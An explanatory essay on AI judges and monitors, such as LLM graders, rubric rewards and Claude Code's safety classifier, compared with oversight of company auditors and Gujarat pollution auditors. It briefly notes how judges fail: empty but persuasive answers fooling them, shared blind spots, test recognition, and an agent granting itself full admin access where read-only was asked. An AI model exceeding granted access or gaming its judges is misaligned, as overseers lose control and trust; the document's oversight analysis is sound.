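# How human institutions oversee their evaluators, and what carries over to AI judges

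## AI judges and the problem of checking the checker

An AI judge is an AI model that scores, compares, reviews or monitors the output of another AI model. Most AI judges are large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots. A developer makes an LLM into a judge mostly by writing instructions that give it the question, the answer and the criteria for a good answer, and ask it for a mark. Yu (2025) explains in *When AIs Judge AIs* that developers began using AI judges because people, though still the most trusted graders of open-ended writing, are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, often disagree with human graders.

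An evaluator is any person, firm, agency or model whose verdict others rely on instead of checking for themselves. AI judges are evaluators, as are company auditors, credit rating agencies, regulators and scientific peer reviewers. The principal is the party that relies on the verdict, such as an investor, the public or an AI developer. Principals have had trouble with human evaluators for decades, and there is good evidence about some of the remedies they tried. It is an open question how much of that evidence applies to AI judges.

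### What the judges do

The simplest job for an AI judge is grading answers. On AlpacaEval, a public test of chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4 read pairs of answers to the same request and picked the better one, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won. Yu reports that a team of open-source models working together won 65.1% of its comparisons, against 57.5% for GPT-4, so the judge did not simply favour itself. On tests of this kind, GPT-4's rankings often correlated with human preferences at 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But GPT-4 could also give a high ranking to a reply with no content if someone had crafted it persuasively enough.

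A judge can also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning a model writes many answers, receives a number for each, and changes so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe how a judge produces that number from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. For a prompt x and an answer y the reward is

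r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where cₖ is a criterion, wₖ its weight, and s the judge's score for that criterion. Suppose the rubric for a question about a baby's fever gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking the child's age and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7. If the judge wrongly credits the question about age as well, the answer earns 10, and training pushes the model towards whatever won the mistaken credit.

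An experiment in *Rubricon* (2026) used the same AI judge for training and testing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, scored the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to 1,204 health prompts, and those scores were used to train Qwen. Gemini then scored the trained model on 500 new prompts, this time against criteria written by human experts. Gemini still decided whether each answer met the criteria, so if it wrongly accepted a type of answer in training, it could do so again in the final test.

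In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe giving one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, running code to test the mathematics and searching the web for earlier work. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar each. The reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. Among committee members who answered a voluntary survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would likely have caught. Humans wrote these papers, which puts the case at the edge of the definition, though Biswas and colleagues note that automated systems now write, criticise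 and revise papers in a loop.

The last job is monitoring. Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands and edits files, used to ask its user before each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that instead inspects each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier caught a mismatch when someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data and it chose a role with full administrative control.

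### How common they are

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used AI judges, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period studied, so AI judges are now more common than human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported comparing the AI judge with human evaluation.

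Evidence from outside the research literature is more scattered but supports the same conclusion. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls one model checking another "a default instrument of AI oversight" and lists its uses as grading benchmarks, filtering training text, supplying rewards and watching deployed systems. In Claude Code, this kind of checking is literally a default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting, and in late October the company began extending it to most of its Claude apps.

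### Who checks the judge

A principal needs a judge when they cannot easily check the work themselves. This also makes it hard for them to tell good verdicts from bad ones, because the obvious way to test a verdict is to check the work. Adding a second judge to check the first does not solve the problem, since the principal has no better way to check the second. Economists have worked out when a principal who plants errors on purpose can stop adding judges, but most developers simply add another judge.

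*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the literature on this practice, known as meta-judging. At AAAI-26, the AI review system criticised and revised its own draft review, a separate critic checked the result, and a person then inspected the critic's findings for problems such as ethical concerns, revealed author names or missing sections. That last check was mostly about form, which left the conference's human reviewers and chairs to notice any errors in the scientific criticism.

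*QUEST* (2026) trained AI agents to write research reports, using an AI judge to supply the reward for the open-ended ones. To test how much depended on the choice of judge, the researchers had the original judge and a different model rank the same three responses on each of 45 tasks. The rankings were identical on 28 tasks, or 62.2%. Two judges ranking at random would match on about one task in six, so these two were clearly responding to something in common. But agreement "cannot distinguish joint correctness from shared error", as Gorbett and colleagues write, and the common factor might have been quality or a style that both models tend to rank highly.

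The same doubt applies to studies of whether AI evaluation works, because many of them use AI judges. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of those measures had ChatGPT compare the human reviews with reviews by another AI model, and that AI models may think alike. King and Worthington also asked former editors to choose between the reviews, but Li doubts that the editors read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth. Li then had two AI models search for other studies. They found about 20, many of which also used AI to judge the reviews. Only a handful asked authors or peer reviewers. Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its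 safety systems had flagged. By those grades, 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval.

Yang and colleagues also used models to read their thousands of papers, with three voting and a fourth correcting. Rather than check every answer, eleven researchers read a random sample of 110 papers. On whether a paper used an AI judge, the models' final answer matched the researchers' 95% of the time. This is a back-check, an independent repeat of a random sample of an evaluator's work. It ends the regress provided that somebody can do the sampled work properly, since checking fewer items doesn't make each one easier to check. Any trained reader can tell whether a paper used an AI judge, although pairs of human readers agreed on it only 89% of the time before a third settled their disputes.

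### Three ways to fail

An evaluator may give a wrong verdict because it benefits from doing so, because it did not do the work, or because it could not see the fault. The verdict can look the same in all three cases.

A couple buying a house might ask the seller's estate agent to recommend a surveyor. The surveyor knows that reporting damp in the cellar could stop the sale, and that agents who lose sales recommend someone else next time. This is an incentive failure, and it can happen without a bribe and perhaps without a conscious lie. When the evaluated party itself chooses and pays the evaluator, the arrangement is called issuer-pays, after bond issuers, which pay agencies to rate their bonds. Capture is the broader term for an evaluator's drift towards serving those it evaluates, whether through money, careers, dependence on their information or a shared outlook.

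Signing the log for every night guard's round without walking any of them is an effort failure. The guard has nothing to gain from a burglary, but walking is tiresome and nobody checks. ICML, another large AI conference, describes a similar failure among its peer reviewers in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. Its organisers detected 795 reviews written using language models by 506 reviewers who had explicitly agreed not to use them. The real number was probably higher. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports an anonymous survey from the 2026 conference in which 22.5% of the responding reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model.

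In a more direct test of attention, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers sessions in which it replaced one harmless permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and some testers may have approved the command because they didn't understand it, not because they weren't paying attention. But the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Boredom explains that drop better than poor understanding does, since it is hard to see why understanding would fade that fast.

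An evaluator and the one it evaluates can share a blind spot, an error that both make, so that neither flags it. If two sisters learned from the same teacher that "accommodation" has one m, one can proofread the other's letter carefully and still miss the mistake. Gorbett and colleagues define false agreement between two checkers as the event that both accept the same false claim. How often it happens depends on whether their errors are correlated, that is, whether they fall on the same items more often than chance would produce. If one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, independent errors would let 0.5% past both. Fully overlapping errors would let through 5%, ten times as many, even though each checker is as accurate as before. Correlated errors are an obvious worry for two models of the same family, meaning models from one developer or built on one base model,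 and researchers have measured substantial overlap between models' errors in general.

A blind spot can also come from missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares AI judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the source text behind it. In its tests, extra skill did not make up for lacking the source. The most capable judge without the source scored 0.217 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real defects and penalises false alarms, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. On a second collection of answers, the best judge without the source averaged 58.7% accuracy across sound and faulty answers, where guessing would give 50%. The worst judge with the source averaged 77.5%.

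### Why one cure does not fit all

In the house example, if the buyers find the surveyor themselves and pay a flat fee, the surveyor no longer has a reason to hide the damp. But a lazy surveyor will still skip the cellar, perhaps more readily, since they get paid either way, and one without a damp meter will still miss the damp.

Back-checks discourage carelessness and can discourage dishonesty. If a second surveyor re-inspects one house in ten, skipping cellars becomes risky, and so does lying, as long as the second surveyor does not depend on the same estate agent. But if both surveyors wrongly learned that a certain stain is harmless, both will pass the house, and their agreement will hide the mistake. Planted errors, which are faults inserted on purpose to see whether the evaluator finds them, can only test for faults the planter thought of. Test recognition, a model's ability to tell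 that it is being tested, may also change how an AI judge behaves.

Rotation is meant to prevent capture by replacing the evaluator on a fixed schedule, so that no long relationship forms. The replacement may be just as lazy, however, and will have the same blind spots if they come from the same school. Bringing in somebody who knows different things helps with blind spots, but does little good if that person's next job depends on a favourable report.

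So the cause of a bias has to be diagnosed before choosing a remedy, which can be difficult with AI judges. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists self-enhancement, a judge's preference for its own output, among their known biases. In a person, that would look like a conflict of interest. But a model may gain nothing from it and may simply rate familiar phrasing as clearer. In that case, the bias is more like the sisters' spelling than the surveyor's referrals, and changing the judge's incentives would not help.

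### What a precedent can show

Suppose somebody found that surveyors hired by buyers report more damp than surveyors hired by sellers, in similar houses in the same town. That would be good evidence that who hires the evaluator changes the verdict. A careful study would also reveal the conditions under which this happened: the surveyors wanted more work, knew who would give it to them, and could recognise damp when they looked for it.

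It would not show that those conditions hold for a model. An AI judge collects no fee, and unless a developer gives it a memory, it has no record of who used it last week. Its training rewards might or might not influence it as money influences the surveyor, and only experiments on models can settle that. The differences can also favour the machine. In Anthropic's study, the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session ran, so a remedy for human fatigue, such as shorter shifts, would not have helped.

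## Company auditors from Enron to the 2026 inspection reports

A company auditor is in much the same position as a surveyor recommended by the seller's agent. Managers prepare a company's financial statements, and many of them earn more when the figures look good. US law therefore requires every publicly traded company to have an outside accounting firm examine its statements. The auditors test samples of transactions, check the company's internal controls (its procedures for preventing errors and fraud) and question the estimates behind the figures. If they are satisfied, they issue a clean opinion, meaning that the statements fairly present the company's finances under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP).

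Investors and lenders rely on an auditor's opinion, but the company being audited pays for it. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein explained in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that managers could then hire and fire their auditors at will. Accounting firms often charged below cost for the first year or two, which gave them a strong reason to keep the client. Many also sold consulting to their audit clients, which could be far more profitable.

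### Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was the seventh largest public company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Much of its trouble came from deals that kept debts and losses off its books. Some were with partnerships called LJM, which Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran and profited from. Others used entities called the Raptors, whose value depended largely on Enron's shares.

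Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had helped design some of these deals. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), put Andersen's fees from Enron in 2000 at about $52 million, with about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron and billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors. Its auditors were therefore judging structures that Enron had paid their colleagues to help build. Most of Enron's directors thought this closeness was an advantage.

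Andersen knew that Enron's accounting was risky. In February 1999 David Duncan, who led the audit, briefed Enron's audit committee, the directors who deal with the auditor. He wrote in his notes for the meeting that Andersen was "on board" with Enron's practices, but that many "push limits" and that others might see them differently. Andersen put Enron in its "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000.

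Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, repeatedly objected to Enron's accounting. He belonged to the firm's Professional Standards Group, which advised its auditors on difficult accounting questions and which, according to Moore and Loewenstein (2004), had been losing influence to the firm's salesmen. Bass began complaining in 1999, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to show on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster, and the audit team accepted it anyway. He also objected to the Raptors, but the Houston auditors wrote memos that wrongly recorded his support and corrected them only in autumn 2001, according to Fox News' *Andersen whistleblower was removed*.

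On 5 February 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and the "intelligent gambling" in Enron's earnings, and decided to keep Enron. They estimated that fees could reach $100 million a year, Fox News reported. The next month, after an Andersen executive had written "Client sees need to replace Carl," Andersen took Carl Bass off the Enron work at Enron's request.

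Enron's directors said they knew nothing of these tensions. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee for over ten years, rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings. When a senator asked whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no and added that "they would not last very long if they did that."

In Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), Andersen admitted one error of judgment, said Enron had withheld information about another partnership, and maintained that its audit had been rigorous. That June, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had collapsed. The Texas accountancy board later stripped Bass of his licence over the Enron audits, though the Associated Press's *Accountants, Texas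 Board Still at Odds Over Enron* describes him as a hero to many accountants.

### Bias without bad intent

Four years before the collapse of Enron, which Andersen audited, Bazerman and colleagues argued that auditors very rarely collude with a client for money by approving accounts they know are wrong. In their view, bias enters while an auditor is forming a judgment, before reporting it. An auditor who wants to keep a client gives more weight to evidence in the client's favour and looks for flaws in the rest, then honestly reports a biased conclusion.

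Their main evidence came from experiments that Loewenstein and others had run on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants played plaintiff or defendant, read the same file and privately predicted what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants did. Neither paying participants for accuracy nor having them write an essay for the other side made a measurable difference. Participants who learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The gap shrank when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file, but auditors know who their client is before they open the books.

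Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 professional auditors from one large firm. Each read five cases in which GAAP gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. On average, the first group approved 29% of the company's accounting and the second 21%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 27 such experiments, so the result is suggestive but not strong. These auditors had recently come from Andersen, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias". Both facts probably made them more careful than usual.

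A second experiment separated the effect of pay from that of loyalty. Members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a fictional company, then privately estimated its value. They earned a $3 bonus if they came close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Asked how much their role had shifted their estimates, sellers' agents said about $0.9 million and buyers' agents about $0.1 million. Agents on a fixed fee also favoured their own side, and the form of payment made no significant difference. A larger bonus might have had more effect. Still, the result suggests a flat fee may not be enough to make an evaluator impartial if one side is still the client.

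Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, suggest how small biases could have led to something like Enron through a process they call moral seduction. One year an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would mean explaining why last year's accounts were acceptable. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are both hiding what they have done.

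If this is how audits fail, telling auditors to be honest will not help much, because most of them already think they are. Penalties are weak because they come late, if at all, whereas an angry client may leave at once. Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make things worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that people who knew of an adviser's conflict did not discount the advice enough, while advisers who had disclosed it felt freer to exaggerate. Later experiments have produced conflicting results. Cain and Banker argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

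Unconscious bias explains only part of what happened at Andersen. Duncan may well have believed that the accounting was defensible. But the partners discussed the dangers openly, and the false memos about Bass are hard to attribute to selective attention. The theory better explains how a team could come to accept such accounts than why the team overrode the colleague who objected.

### What Congress changed

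In June 2000, before Enron failed, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients. Accounting firms lobbied hard against the plan, and 46 members of Congress contacted the SEC's chairman to question it. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, also questioned it, in a letter that Duncan had written, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues. The SEC settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work.

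After Enron and a larger scandal at the telephone company WorldCom, the U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It banned auditors from providing their clients with bookkeeping, financial information systems, internal auditing and several other services. Tax work remained legal with the audit committee's approval. The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must now leave the client after five years, but their firm can stay indefinitely. The act also required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors and gave them the job of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor.

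Enron shows the limits of that last change. Its audit committee already had a duty to ensure the auditor's independence and was chaired by a former accounting professor, but it had little contact with the auditors and no desire to press them.

The act's largest innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and punishes violations. It inspects firms with 100 or more public company clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its original inspection programme did not cover the tiny firm that audited Bernard Madoff's brokerage.

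Moore, Tetlock and colleagues thought that Congress had left the main conflict in place. They wanted auditors to do only audits, under a fixed contract of perhaps five years during which the client could not fire them, after which a different firm would take over. They also wanted auditors to make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's. The experiment with the former Andersen auditors offers little support for this, since making their own valuation first did not significantly change their approvals. The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen made a more radical proposal, that companies buy insurance against errors in their accounts and let the insurer hire the auditor. Congress adopted neither proposal, and it did not consider assigning auditors at random, as a later experiment with environmental auditors did.

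These critics did not persuade Mark Nelson, another accounting researcher, who argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier. Nelson's call for more data was reasonable, since Moore, Tetlock and colleagues themselves acknowledged that there was only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors made audits worse, and that studies of consulting fees had reached conflicting results.

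### Did inspection and rotation help?

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because they began for all large US firms at about the same time. Some foreign governments, however, refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors had clients with shares listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) finds that auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls than those it could not, and that their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but this is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. In Emory Business' *Exploring the scholarly inquiry of Kathryn Kadous* (2015), Kadous, an audit researcher and former accountant, also credits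 the board with improving audits, though she says the profession has yet to address unconscious bias.

The inspectors, however, judge an audit mainly from the auditor's file and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. An audit firm that knows which file they will ask for can therefore improve its inspection results by improving that file.

In 2015, after a run of poor inspection results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, an official at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board would inspect. Cynthia Holder followed him from the board to KPMG. In 2016 and 2017 she obtained further lists of planned inspections from Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. Senior KPMG staff had colleagues review the listed audits again and, in some cases, revise the working papers after KPMG had issued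 its opinion. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner reported being tipped off that the board would inspect one of her audits. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for the scheme and for its auditors' cheating on internal training tests.

This was regulatory capture through career incentives, and it removed the surprise that a back-check depends on. Because KPMG had the list of audits to be inspected, it could put extra effort into those and leave the rest unchanged.

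The evidence on rotation is more mixed. Several older studies found that audits got worse as the relationship with the client lengthened, but a new auditor has to learn the client's business. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, who favoured changing firms, conceded that research on compulsory firm rotation pointed both ways. Evidence from China on rotating individual partners is more encouraging. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014) that auditors required more corrections to clients' accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. A departing partner has good reason to correct errors before the successor examines the same accounts.

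### The fall to 8%

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market, the rate was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections and 20% in the 2024 inspections. It fell to 8% in the 2025 inspections, according to reports the board published in August 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for each firm and for the next two largest.

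| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The drop in the Big Four's deficiency rate is unlikely to be luck. About 50 of 255 inspected audits were deficient in 2024, and about 20 of 256 in 2025. If the underlying rate had been about 14% in both years, two samples of this size would typically differ by around 3 percentage points, but these differed by almost 12. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who spent twelve years at the PCAOB, puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. He gives 1 in 6,000 for EY alone, which overstates the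 case a little because EY was singled out for having the largest drop. The AI model Claude did both calculations, and Kramer checked them.

It is still unclear what changed, but one possibility is the choice of audits. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), the board says it picked 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected for their risk and 12 at random, while a special team chose the other four. It warns that this mix varies, so results may not be comparable across years.

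Another possible explanation is that the audits really improved. The rate was already falling, and in March 2025 the PCAOB credited its pressure on the firms for the decline. EY points to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Deloitte to its "AI-powered approach". The 2025 inspections covered financial years that mostly ended in 2024, so the auditors had probably finished much of the work before the board's chair, Erica Williams, left office in July 2025. They are therefore unlikely to have been relying on a softer board.

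A more lenient board could still have changed the findings afterwards, and Kramer suspects it did. The SEC replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that penalties halved to about $17.6 million, although the board had finalised most of the 2025 cases before Williams left.

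Kramer also finds the dates of the reports odd. The previous year, all the Big Four reports had the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Firms see a draft and have 30 days to ask the board to change it, and they can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Kramer thinks one or more firms may have got findings removed, most likely by the board. The board's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY. Kramer wants confirmation that neither took part in any EY appeal, and admits that his theory involves "piling one speculation on top of another".

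The disagreement is about fewer audits than the headline figures suggest. Kramer estimates that the earlier trend would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17% anyway. Across 256 audits, the actual result differs from that by about 16 to 24 audits. Either the removal of a few findings at each firm or a somewhat faster improvement could explain the gap. The figures for BDO and Grant Thornton do not show which explanation is right. Both firms improved, which fits either better auditing across the industry or gentler inspections. Inspectors were clearly still looking for serious deficiencies, since they found them in a third of the two firms' audits.

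The Center for Audit Quality, which represents public company auditors, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that people read too much into these rates. It points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. But the PCAOB says it often cannot tell from an auditor's file whether the accounts are wrong, so the low number of corrections may partly reflect what its inspectors can see.

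Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would show whether the board removed findings. The law keeps the drafts confidential, but audit firms may share them with their clients' audit committees. Kramer urges the committees to ask for them.

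## An experiment that changed who chose and paid environmental auditors

The best evidence on what happens when an evaluator stops depending on the evaluated party for work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms cannot show this, because American companies went on choosing and paying their auditors after Enron. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system in which plants no longer picked or directly paid the people who measured their pollution. The other 240 stayed under the old system.

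### How the old system worked

In 1995 farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the trial's funders. In response, the Gujarat High Court required yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute, on top of inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

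The rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose theirs. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a stricter rule than the one for auditors of American companies. But the plant still chose and paid its auditor, which made this an issuer-pays arrangement.

Judging by the prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued, unsuccessfully, to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the board was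 ignoring them.

### Readings just under the limit

To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. They did this near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors.

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler chimney, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit and only 7% above it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the engineers' readings were within the legal limits, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher.

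The engineers' readings did not bunch below the limit as the auditors' did. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants already met. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, which may explain part of the gap. But emissions vary too much for most plants to hit such a narrow band on purpose.

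The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted to protect a client had no reason to hide low readings. More likely, some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything, which would mean the false reports came from a lack of effort as well as bad incentives.

### The four changes

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. Plants could no longer shop around for a lenient one, so a reputation for leniency no longer helped auditors win business.

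The researchers also paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.

The third change was back-checks. Engineers from the colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the chance that a reading would be repeated, but not which ones would be. The colleges audited only a more polluting class of plants, so they did not compete with these auditors for clients.

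In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. They scored each reading as

d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

where the standard deviation measures how widely the readings for that pollutant vary. For sulphur dioxide it was 108 parts per million. An auditor who reported 38, just under the limit of 40, when the back-check found 64 would score −0.24. The researchers averaged the scores for water pollutants and for air pollutants, then took the mean of the two. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

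### Effects on reports and on pollution

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. For particulates, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just under the limit, while the back-checks put 14% there. The exact size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain, because about 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to make the plants that filed resemble the whole sample, the reduction was 19 points.

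About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the drop in air pollution, 0.05, was too small to distinguish from zero. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. Those plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the four economists belong to, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which overstates how broad the reduction was.

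The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and their other readings were high too.

Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth of readings, so the share within the legal limits barely rose. The dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if an audit was honest. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. Honest audits might have done little to reduce river pollution if the board had not been willing to punish polluters.

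Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does, and that the cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which change did the work?

The researchers tested the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The trial therefore does not directly show how much each change contributed.

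Some audit firms worked under both systems at once: 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. At plants in the new system, the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining the trial. It also did not come simply from the extra income making firms better at their job, since they would have had that money at all their plants. But this comparison cannot separate the effects of assignment, payment and back-checks, because all three differed between the two kinds of plant. The result is also less certain when measured by the gap between a firm's readings and the back-checks. If the new system had no effect on that gap, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in eight.

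The bonus began a year after the other changes, which helps separate its effect from theirs. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate. However, everyone in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise. For example, the researchers explained the bonus by showing auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, and this feedback alone may have made them more careful. Reported pollution was already higher under the new system in the first year, so the other changes had some effect without the bonus.

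The evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own is weaker. Audit firms whose readings the engineers had recently repeated became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check them there too. If so, back-checks can help even when the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

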